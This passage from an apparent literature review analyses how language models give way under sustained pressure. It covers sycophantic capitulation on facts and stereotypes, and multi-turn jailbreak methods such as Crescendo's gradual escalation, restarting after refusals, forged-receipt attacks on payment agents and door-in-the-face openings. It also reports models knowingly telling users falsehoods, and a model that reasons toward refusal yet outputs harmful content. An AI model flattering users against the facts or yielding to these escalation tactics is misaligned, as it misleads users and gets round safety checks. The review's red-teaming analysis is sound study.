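| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |
| **Stereotypes** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
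| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

The hazard is level or falling in six of the eight rows. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false premises, it rises slightly, from 23% to 27%, but only because the first block has four pushes and the second has five. The average per push goes from 6.5% to 6.0%. The rise for DeepSeek V4 Pro also disappears after adjusting for the number of pushes.

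Gemini 3.1 Pro on false premises is the clearest exception. Its hazard per push rose from about 15% in the first block to about 32% in the second. Had it stayed at 15%, about 27 of the 49 remaining questions would have collapsed in turns 6 to 10, but 42 did. The later blocks for this model are nearly meaningless because they start with only seven, four and three questions. GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes is the other exception, with no collapses before turn 6 and ten in turns 6 to 10. If its 20 collapses had been equally likely to fall on any of the 24 pushes, we would expect three or four in the first four pushes, and there would be none about one time in 40. Since we looked at eight rows, this result is only suggestive.

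SPINE's early failures also look different from those in the scripted tests, because they are spread out within the first four pushes. Tang and colleagues report the average turn of collapse, counting every run that lasts beyond turn 5 as a 5. On false premises, this average is 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all the early collapses had come at the first push, the averages would have been about 4.2 and 3.4.

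The reliability of the late collapses depends partly on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 graded every reply, and it also played the user and was one of the models under test. On 100 replies, half of which it had marked as collapses, it agreed with a human reader 88% of the time. That is respectable for a single reply, but the judge has up to 24 chances to end a SPINE run wrongly. If it mistook a firm reply for a collapse 1% of the time, 21% of runs would end in a false collapse, which is about the collapse rate recorded for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on stereotypes. The strict definition of collapse should keep such mistakes rare, but their rate can't be worked out from the agreement figure.

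The strict definition also misses many cases of giving way. In 21 of the 26 false-premise runs that Claude Sonnet 5 survived, it dropped the correct fact in at least one reply without quite asserting the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered discriminatory advice in 16 of the 38 stereotype runs it survived.

For the four models whose reasoning is visible, Tang and colleagues checked whether the reasoning still contained the correct position when the model gave in. It did in 50–89% of the cases they analysed, depending on the model and scenario. They infer that the models still had the fact and chose to please the user. This is hard to dispute in some runs. When DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in about the traffic lights at turn 12, its reasoning had described agreeing as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. The finding is weaker as a general measure, though, because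 by turn 12 the conversation contains many of the model's own statements of the correct fact, and the reasoning may only be repeating them.

### Why a user who argues back gets further

Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 0.5% of plain facts after three pushes in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, but collapsed on 40% of false premises after four in SPINE. It could reason before replying only in SPINE, which if anything should have helped it there. A gap that large within the first few turns must come from the questions, the way the user argues or what counts as a failure, not from the length of the conversation.

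Tang and colleagues measured the second of these by swapping out parts of their simulated user, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the target and the false premises as questions:

| Simulated user | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 50% | 92% |
| Weaker model playing the user | 46% | 75% |
| Only four tactics | 33% | 81% |
| Fixed scripts from SYCON Bench | 20% | not run |

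About eight points of each figure are probably questions that the model got wrong at turn 1. If those are excluded, four pushes from the fixed scripts made the model drop its correct answer on about 13% of the remaining questions, and four from the full version did so on about 46%. The third row uses the same four tactics as the scripts, so the rise from 20% to 33% shows roughly what the user gains by writing each push in response to the last reply. The rise from 33% to 50% comes from a wider choice of tactics. The weaker user did almost as well as the full version by turn 5 but fell well behind by turn 25, perhaps because it ran short of good new arguments. These results come from one target model and 100 questions.

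*Jagged Judges* makes a similar comparison with nine models, across ten pushes. The models judge matters such as whether a text is toxic or machine-written, and a user then disputes their verdicts. Under each of three of the milder scripted challenges, the models kept about 80% of their verdicts, and repeating the challenge after the second push made almost no difference. An adaptive persuader, again a language model, did no better than these scripts at the first push. It then changed more verdicts as the pushes continued, and by the tenth the models kept only about half. Adapting may help only after the first push because the persuader has little to respond to before then.

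The paper's headline result is that the adaptive persuader changed 62–91% of verdicts, much more than those curves imply. This figure may count a verdict as changed if any of the three persuader models changed it. The researchers also selected borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the scripted challenges' success rate was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the adaptive persuader's was about the same.

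Varying the challenges helps only if the added ones are better. Cycling through the researchers' four scripted challenges in random order changed fewer verdicts than repeating the strongest one, an invented consensus of reviewers, ten times. SPINE's user gained from its wide choice of tactics, but it also wrote a new argument for each question, whereas the scripted appeal to experts stayed the same whatever the model had just said.

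The results also depend on how failure is defined. In *Jagged Judges*, some verdicts are a choice between two labels and others are ratings from 1 to 5, and a rating counts as changed only if it moves by about two points. When the user repeated the mildest scripted challenge ten times, 14.0% of the two-way verdicts had changed after the first push and 26.7% after the tenth. For ratings, the figures were 0.5% and 12.3%. At a steady 0.5% per push, only about 5% of ratings would have changed by the end, so the later pushes were more effective than the first. A rating can slip one point at a time without either step alone counting as a failure. Similarly, under SPINE's definition, a model can concede more and more of the user's case for several turns before it fails by asserting the false premise outright. The scripted tests of facts count a failure only when the model adopts the user's answer,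 which it can do in one step.

The two studies ask different kinds of questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* uses plain facts, such as the capital of France, and puzzles that stop causing trouble once a model has time to solve them. SPINE uses false premises that real people believe. A model can't settle these by reasoning from clues it has been given, so the user can always say more. When the user followed scripts from SYCON Bench instead of adapting, DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave way on about 13% of the premises, several times the rate for plain facts in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. This suggests that the questions account for some of the gap.

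The two studies also got different results for emotional appeals, probably because they differ in how the user comes to make them. In SPINE, the model's position weakened on 44.3% of the turns in which the user appealed to emotion, against 21.6% for flat disagreement. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, adding an emotional appeal worked slightly less well than plain repetition. The second study applied every type of pressure to every question, so its comparison is fair, though each emotional appeal was a single stock sentence. In SPINE, the user chose its tactic after reading the model's reply. If it tended to sound hurt or fed up when the model was already wavering, emotional appeals would look powerful even if any other kind of pressure would have worked just as well.

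Scripts can produce late failures too, if the most effective message comes late. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent about 60 models a fixed script of four messages in each of nine scenes, regardless of how they replied. When the user insisted that 5 × 9 is 54, 43% of failures came in the first reply. When the user announced that they were leaving nursing school a semester early to run an online shop, about four in five failures came at the third message, in which the user asks the model to just be happy for them. In most of those cases, the model took back its warning without endorsing the plan. Models may well be no more susceptible to pressure at the third message than at the first, because the user had not asked for that earlier. Newer models gave way less often overall, as did models that scored higher on a public index of capability (the rank correlation between score and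 failure rate was −0.64 in one set of scenes and −0.69 in the other).

These considerations resolve most of the conflict. The hazard tends to fall in both kinds of test, as it would if models differed only in which answers they could be pushed to change. It falls almost to nothing under a fixed script, because a model that has resisted a challenge once will usually resist the same wording again. It falls more slowly when each challenge adds something new. Pulipaka and colleagues object that SPINE is close to a continuous cross-examination and unlike an ordinary conversation, and most users would run out of arguments or patience well before turn 25.

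The loss of the easiest questions can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's jump after turn 5. The model may have become easier to sway because it had already conceded part of the point, or the simulated user may have switched to more effective arguments after its first few failed. On false premises, the tactic that weakened models second most often was complaining of having already explained the point several times, which worked in 72% of the turns where the user tried it. That complaint would make no sense at turn 2. SPINE's tactic figures pool all turns, so they don't show whether Gemini met this complaint mostly in turns 6 to 10. Trying the arguments that succeeded in those later turns at turn 2 of a new conversation would help distinguish the two explanations, but Tang and colleagues did not do this.

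## Do refusals wear down when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request?

A user who disputes a fact has to keep arguing for the same answer, but a user who wants something harmful can also change the request. They can reword it after a refusal, invent a respectable purpose for it, or start with something harmless and approach the real goal in stages. The staged approach differs from the others because it can work without the model ever refusing, rather than by wearing down a refusal.

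### Asking for a little at a time

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known jailbreak based on gradual escalation. The attacker opens with a general question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks for a small extension of something the model has just written. No single message looks very harmful, and the model itself has written most of the troubling text in the context. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. They suggest that Crescendo works because models follow patterns and pay attention to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

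In manual tests on ten tasks and seven models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, Crescendo succeeded in 69 of the 70 task-model combinations, with up to four attempts per task. An automated version beat other jailbreaks, including many-shot prompts (single prompts filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies), by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

When a model refused during a Crescendo attack, the researchers usually edited the rejected message and sent it again, which removed the refusal from the context. Where the chat service didn't allow edits, they started a new conversation. So when a model finally complied, its context often contained no refusals. Crescendo is therefore poor evidence that refusals weaken under pressure, although it is good evidence that an attacker can get around them.

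Newer models resist this pressure better, though unevenly. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an automated Crescendo on 159 harmful requests. It succeeded on 79% of them with GPT-4o, 63% with Gemini 3 Pro, 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25% with GPT-5. All four models now have successors. With a different method of retrying and rewording failed messages, the rate rose to 39% for GPT-5 but fell to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

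### Fifty replies under pressure

Salmani and Lewis simulated a user who keeps pursuing one harmful goal without any specialised jailbreak technique. The same model played both the user and the assistant, so neither side was more capable. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for information about building weapons.

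They measure the length of a conversation by depth, which counts messages from both speakers. The opening request is depth 0, the model's replies have odd numbers and the user's later messages have even ones. Depth 11 is the model's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its 51st. For the shorter conversations, both sides wrote two versions of every message, producing a tree of 2,048 conversations. The researchers generated ten trees for each model and request. For the longer conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier marked as safe.

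| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline comes early. The share of safe replies drops by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies. The starting figures are uncertain because each is based on only 20 replies, two versions of the first reply in each of ten trees. A model that gives 20 safe replies in a row could still have a failure rate of more than 10%.

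These rates include replies after a first failure, so they could decline even if the chance of a safe reply being followed by an unsafe one stayed constant. Suppose that chance is always 14%, and the chance of an unsafe reply being followed by a safe one is always 9%. If the model's first reply is safe, 56% of its sixth replies and 39% of its 51st will be safe, almost exactly the figures for GPT-OSS-20B on weapons. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two measurements, so this doesn't show that GPT-OSS-20B behaves that way, only that the table is compatible with late messages being no more effective than early ones. Salmani and Lewis also describe a further decline near the end of the long conversations, which counts against constant chances because they would have made the rate level off long before. The number of first failures at each depth would help settle this, and they recommend that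 future tests measure the time to the first unsafe reply.

Salmani and Lewis also argue that the latest message alone can't explain the decline. Beyond depths of about 30 to 40, the classifier marked roughly half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe, a larger share than early on, yet the model's replies kept getting less safe. If models responded only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies. Salmani and Lewis accept that a message can look harmless and still pursue the harmful goal, for example by asking for more detail about an earlier answer. The milder messages may also partly result from the model's failures, since a user who is already getting what they want has no need to press. The finding still suggests that the conversation history matters, but it can't separate the effects of the earlier pressure, the model's own concessions and the harmful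 material already in the context. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone causes the decline.

A single classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of Llama Guard with human readers. That version wrongly marked 60% of the harmless replies from a small DeepSeek model as unsafe, but none of those from GPT-4.1-mini. If the classifier wrongly flagged a constant share of harmless replies, the measured safe share would be too low throughout, but it would still fall only if the model failed more often. False alarms could become more common later, however, if long conversations produce more borderline replies, or if earlier messages affect how a classifier given the whole exchange labels a late reply.

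Some other tests found that early refusals tend to last. In *ADVERSA*, an attacking model had up to ten rounds to get Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.2 to carry out one of five harmful tasks. The target model complied in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. The other 11 conversations ran to the end, and none of the 85 or more attacks after the second round succeeded. The replies varied at first but settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10. Part of this resistance may be due to a weak attacker. The researcher had trained it on single-message attacks, and it tended to drift from its goal in long conversations.

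*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that five-turn attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover after the model refused in the first two turns, whereas attacks on GPT-OSS-20B rarely succeeded after an early refusal. GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the models whose safe replies fell by about half in Salmani and Lewis's test. However, He and colleagues count a reply as a failure only if it is harmful with respect to the original request, while Llama Guard can mark a reply as unsafe for other reasons. Early refusals are also more common for the hardest requests, which would be less likely to succeed later anyway.

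### One prompt against a whole conversation

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by Cisco, is the largest recent comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models. Conley and Chang tested 15 models from five companies with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.19–64.91% of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.89–88.30%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

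| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

An earlier Cisco study of open-weight models found multi-turn attack success rates of 25.86–92.78%, two to ten times the single-turn rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Conley and Chang's newer results are less uniform. All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, which would be surprising if long conversations generally wore models down. Gradual escalation was the least successful of the five multi-turn strategies they compared, at 20.04% across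 all models, against 29.89% for role-play.

The comparison is useful to a company choosing a model because it shows that a low failure rate on single prompts does not guarantee a low one in conversation. It does much less to explain why the rates differ, since the two tests used different prompts and tactics, and the multi-turn attacker could change its approach after each reply. The units also differ, because the multi-turn figure is a share of attacks, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

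### More turns or more attempts?

Some researchers do conclude that longer conversations weaken refusals. The automated attacker in *AutoAdv* (2025) succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper credits the attacker's use of feedback, but also says that extended interaction appears to erode the model's defences. *M2S* (2025) cites a similar contrast from 2024, when human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time. Those attacks differed in whether a human or a machine carried them out, as well as in the number of turns.

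But five turns also give an attacker five chances. Even if refusals never weakened, five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, slightly more often than *AutoAdv* did. Real attempts will fall short of 88% because some requests are harder than others.

Song and colleagues sent scripted multi-turn attacks to models up to ten times, starting a new conversation each time so that nothing could carry over between attempts. One set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 38% of the time at the first attempt. If all the attacks had been equally difficult, 91% would have succeeded within five attempts, but only 78% did. A jump from 35% to 86% is therefore a little more than fresh attempts might be expected to produce. Extra attempts could still account for most of it, and feedback could account for the rest. The models and attacks differ, so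 this comparison is only a rough guide.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes the same objection to counting a success at any turn. It argues that an attacker with N turns should be compared with a single-turn attacker who has N attempts. It favors scoring only the final turn, which gives every attacker one chance. This makes attacks easier to compare but misses any harmful reply the model gave earlier in the conversation.

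Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of attempts directly by running five multi-turn attacks with two different budgets. The generous budget allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, including retries and restarts. The tight one allowed ten exchanges and no restarts. They also checked how many successes survived when three different automated judges all had to agree. These are the results for GPT-5:

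| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 50, all judges agree | Up to 10, all judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| XTeaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |

The success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and XTeaming fell by 20 to 35 percentage points when they were allowed fewer attempts, so much of their success came from being able to try again. Foot-in-the-Door lost little from having fewer attempts, but it lost nearly all of its success under the stricter judging. Crescendo's success rate barely changed, so extra attempts can't explain it.

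Feedback may better explain Crescendo's success. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Crescendo and XTeaming did best when the budget was small and all the judges had to agree. Replacing Crescendo's method of writing messages with the other attacks' methods sharply reduced its success. SPINE's simulated user argued about facts, and it also did better when it could respond to the model's replies.

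*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) also suggests that long conversations help mainly attackers who learn from feedback. It compares several attackers on the same GPT-4-family models over the same number of turns. For an attacker that remembers which approaches the model has refused, cumulative success keeps climbing, while other attackers often plateau early. If additional turns alone weakened these models, all the attackers should have benefited.

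Song and colleagues' benchmark appears to show the opposite. It contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six user messages. The messages can't be adjusted in response to feedback, and the comparison allows only one attempt per conversation, but the advantage over single prompts still grew with the number of turns. For the categories of request where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. However, the researchers included only conversations that had already succeeded against several models, and grouped them by how many turns they took to succeed. The single prompts also came from a different attack generator. The result therefore shows that some scripted conversations work where some single prompts fail, but not that adding turns to an attack makes it more effective.

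### Comparing attacks with equal budgets

To separate the effect of conversation from the effect of extra attempts, a study has to give both kinds of attacker the same number of calls to the target model. The study by He et al. comes closest, with roughly equal numbers of calls. The table shows the average success rate of four of the attacks they tested, across three sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B | All three |
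|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71% | 47% | 4% | 41% |
| PAIR | Single-turn | 30% | 26% | 4% | 20% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 37% | 37% | 35% | 37% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 56% | 22% | 8% | 29% |

The best single-turn attack beat both multi-turn ones on the first two models, so conversation has no general advantage when the number of attempts is similar. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, single prompts hardly ever worked, while ActorAttack succeeded about a third of the time. Spreading a request over several messages can therefore work on that model when repeated single prompts fail. But Crescendo also uses several messages and did far worse, so the number of turns doesn't explain ActorAttack's success. He and colleagues also trained a multi-turn attacker that did better overall than the attacks in the table, though the training gave it an advantage.

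In other comparisons, the advantage of using several turns was also small or depended on the circumstances. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to manipulate another into misusing its tools. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for one allowed up to three turns. Both attackers wrote messages of about 70 tokens. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that whether a multi-turn search beats a single-turn one depends on the task and the model, although later turns always revealed some new failures.

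*APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents can be talked into unauthorised payments. Nearly all the benefit of using several turns came from attacks based on forged receipts, which succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts but only 1 of 2,184 single-turn ones. Attackers who simply claimed to have authority succeeded in 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts and 5 of 18,885 single-turn ones. If long conversations made the agents generally more compliant, these false claims should have benefited more from the extra turns.

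Trained attackers may not need a long conversation. The attacker in *PsychJail* (2026) could use up to five turns, but its successes came at turn 1.2 to 1.4 on average. Its training rewarded early success, so this doesn't show that later messages would have been less effective. The early successes do mean that most of the later turns in its conversations come after the model has already failed.

### After the first failure

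If a model keeps failing after it first gives way, the per-turn failure rate rises. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, describe models that give an unsafe reply and then repeat it for the rest of the conversation. They ran 450 conversations of 15 turns in which an attacking model sought dangerous technical information from one of three small reasoning models. Other models then judged the visible reply and the written reasoning separately.

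Qwen-4B-Thinking, one of the three, sometimes concluded in its reasoning that the request was harmful and should be refused, but still supplied the harmful content in its reply. This happened in 10–14% of its replies, depending on what the model had been told about monitoring. Kasu and colleagues report that the model could then keep repeating the unsafe reply until the end of the conversation. It may be copying its earlier reply from the context even though its reasoning has reached a different conclusion.

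The study shows that lock-in happens, but not how often. The published rates pool all 15 turns, so they don't show how likely a model is to fail again after failing once. A score based on the final turn would catch a model that was still giving unsafe replies at the end, but it would not show when the failure began or how many unsafe replies the user received. The paper's claim that such scores hide the problem is therefore only partly right. All the conversations concerned one type of request, and the judges were small models.

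In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used four single-turn jailbreaks on 15 models, all since superseded, and then asked further harmful questions in the same conversation. After a successful jailbreak, the models on average gave harmful answers to 53–65% of follow-up questions on the same subject, depending on the jailbreak. They gave harmful answers to 20–29% of unrelated harmful questions, but that figure includes conversations in which the first jailbreak had failed.

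The gap doesn't measure how much a first failure weakens a model, because there is no baseline for the related questions. They mostly asked for more detail about the answer the model had just given, so they would make little sense in a new conversation. The researchers also found that 9–12% of the benchmark's questions got a harmful answer when asked as unrelated follow-ups, even though the jailbreak had failed on them directly. But each question appeared as a follow-up about ten times on average, so extra attempts could again explain part of the gain.

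*Reject, Remember, Retry* found that once a model had begun to engage with a harmful task, the attack was two to five times as likely to succeed later. If the model's replies then came to look riskier, the chance of success rose little further. This pattern fits a single important step from refusing to engaging better than a steady slide towards compliance. But the models may have engaged more often with requests that they were always likely to grant.

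Replaying a conversation with the first unsafe reply rewritten as a refusal would show whether one failure causes the next. He and colleagues and *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) remove earlier turns from attacks, but they do so to find out which turns the final request depended on, not whether a model that has already failed would recover.

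## Is it the number of turns or what the earlier turns contain?

What the earlier turns contain clearly matters a great deal. In experiments that keep the final request the same and change only the messages before it, a single earlier exchange has raised or lowered compliance by more than 30 percentage points. Many successful attacks also still work without the first half of their messages. But most of these conversations are very short, so they can't rule out that the number of turns has a separate effect late in a long conversation.

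### One exchange before the same question

The door-in-the-face technique, from social psychology, is to make a large request that the other person will probably refuse, then a smaller one. In a 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

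Each of the 60 test questions asks for one unflattering opinion about a type of real institution, for example which advertising agency does least about its long-standing problems. Models often decline to answer. Every conversation ended with one of these questions, worded the same way each time, but what came before it varied. Some conversations contained only the test question. In others, the user first asked a harmless question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer, and the model answered. In a third group, the user first made a much more extreme version of the request, asking the model to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In a fourth group, the user first made an equally extreme request on a different subject.

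Each model received every question ten times with each opening. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as compliance. The judges saw only the final question and the reply. The table shows how often each model complied when asked directly, and the change in percentage points after each opening. Jordan tested the unrelated requests in a separate run with its own set of direct questions, so the changes in that column are relative to slightly different baseline rates.

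| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an extreme request on another subject | After an extreme version of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
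| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, though the drop could be due to chance for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, which rarely answered even when asked directly. If an extra turn weakened refusals by itself, compliance should have gone up. It isn't clear why it fell, but a factual exchange may lead the model to keep to facts and make it less willing to offer an unsupported opinion.

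The drop also seems specific to these questions. Jordan repeated the test on six models with public benchmark requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. For the five models with at least 30 such requests, the published differences imply that a harmless opening changed compliance by between −3 and +5 points.

Extreme requests had more varied effects. After an extreme request, Opus 5 answered the smaller question 65.8% of the time, up from 29.3%. The other two Opus models and Sonnet 5 also complied more, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less. All nine models complied more when the extreme request was a version of the same question than when it was about something else, although the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.7 points.

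Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with a refusal they have just given. A model that declines to give an objective ranking because it would be guessing can still offer a hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declines to write harmful instructions can't consistently write a shorter set. This explanation fits the results, but Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not test it directly.

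Some of the gain for Opus 5 comes from conversations in which it did not fully refuse the extreme request. It fully refused 57.5% of the time, and after those refusals it answered the smaller question in 42.3% of conversations. In the rest, where it had often already given much of the ranking, it answered the smaller question at least 97% of the time. When Jordan counts only full refusals and compares each question with itself, the gain is still 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting.

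The gain disappeared on the benchmark requests, most of which ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model complied significantly more after an extreme version of the request. Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less, but that could be chance, since there were only 30 requests. Refusing a different request from the same category lowered compliance in all five models with enough data, by roughly 6 to 28 points. The request mattered far more than anything before it. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models complied every time with 263 of them.

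The main experiment covers one narrow family of requests, and its longest conversations have two user messages. Declining to name a complacent advertising agency isn't a warranted refusal of the kind safety training is meant to protect, so a model that later answers hasn't capitulated. Because the harmless openings were always on the same subject and the unrelated ones were nearly always refused, Jordan can't separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of having just refused. Separating them would require an opening that is both harmless and unrelated.

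*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports a small test in which one harmless question on the same topic, with the model's answer, came before each clearly harmful request from two benchmarks. It measured whether the model's internal state still matched the pattern associated with refusing. The match rate was 93.0% without the extra exchange and 89.5% with it, a slight weakening at most. This internal signal is only a proxy for what the model would have written.

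For factual questions, *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) compares conversation histories with the same number of turns across 14 combinations of model and dataset. It measures how much of the effect of earlier messages persists after a final instruction to answer factually. The remaining effect was 0.303 on the paper's scale when the user had pressed for a wrong answer, and −0.007 when the user had sent neutral messages. Repeatedly pressing for the correct answer left the models favouring it, so repetition and confidence are not harmful in themselves. However, the neutral messages were reminders to be factual, which might have protected the models' answers and hidden a small effect of length.

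### How much of its history an attack needs

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson take multi-turn jailbreaks that have already made progress and delete messages from the beginning. They send the attacker's remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the target model writes new replies. If the shortened attack gets about as far as the original, the deleted messages didn't need to be in the target's context.

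Suppose the original attack reaches a score of v at turn j, and replaying only its last k messages reaches a score of w(k). The effective horizon, H, is the smallest number of messages that does the job:

H = min { k : w(k) ≥ v − ε }

Here ε is the drop in score the researchers will accept. Dividing H by j gives the share of the history the attack needs. If a five-message attack still works with its last two messages but not with the last one alone, H is 2 and the share is 0.4.

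The researchers ran two attack methods, one against Llama 3.3 70B and the other against Llama 3.1 8B, for up to five turns on 200 harmful requests. For each successful attack, they measured the share of its messages needed for it to work. In two-turn attacks, this share averaged 0.73 with one method and 0.68 with the other. Since the share in a two-turn attack can only be 0.5 or 1, 54% and 64% of these successful attacks worked with the final message alone. In longer attacks, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger test with 1,500 requests, the 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average share of 0.51, or about two and a half messages out of five.

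Deleting the first half of a conversation often leaves the attack just as successful, even though it shortens the text, removes whatever the model conceded there and moves the final message to an earlier turn. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every message makes the model a little more likely to give way. But most five-turn attacks needed more than their final message, so some of the earlier conversation does matter.

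The attackers may still have needed the deleted messages, because they write each message using the target's earlier replies and might never have found the messages that worked without them. The effective horizon measures how much the target has to read, so it leaves out any extra turns the attacker needed for its search.

It may also make the necessary history look shorter than it is, because the measure takes the shortest version that works, and a short version can succeed by luck. Wei, Lee and Erichson suggest repeating the replays to get more reliable estimates. The method would also miss a modest effect of turn position. For example, an attack that works 80% of the time late in a conversation and 60% of the time early would usually appear not to need its early turns.

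The same paper asks how far ahead a defence needs to look while it is being trained. TurnGate, a safeguard that decides at every turn whether to let a conversation continue, learns from a reward for each decision. In its original training, the credit for a decision at turn i also includes the rewards from all later turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson instead cut the sum off after K further turns:

A(i) = r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(min(i+K, T))

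Here r is the reward at each turn and T is the last turn. With K = 0, the safeguard learns only from the immediate result of each decision. Versions trained with longer windows generally did better when all versions used the same blocking threshold. But when the researchers tuned the threshold for each version on separate data, the difference almost disappeared. The scores for different windows had a standard deviation of only 0.16%, and K = 0 did nearly as well as the full sum. This result is about how to assign credit during training. It doesn't show that a safeguard can ignore earlier turns, because TurnGate still read the same dialogue before each decision.

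### What changes inside the model

A few earlier turns may make the final request seem like a natural continuation of a harmless conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for signs of this inside Llama 3 8B and a version of it further trained to resist jailbreaks.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, which also depends on the text before that token. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from these numbers whether a token belonged to a harmful or a harmless reply. They trained it only on single exchanges, and it was right more than 99% of the time on new single exchanges.

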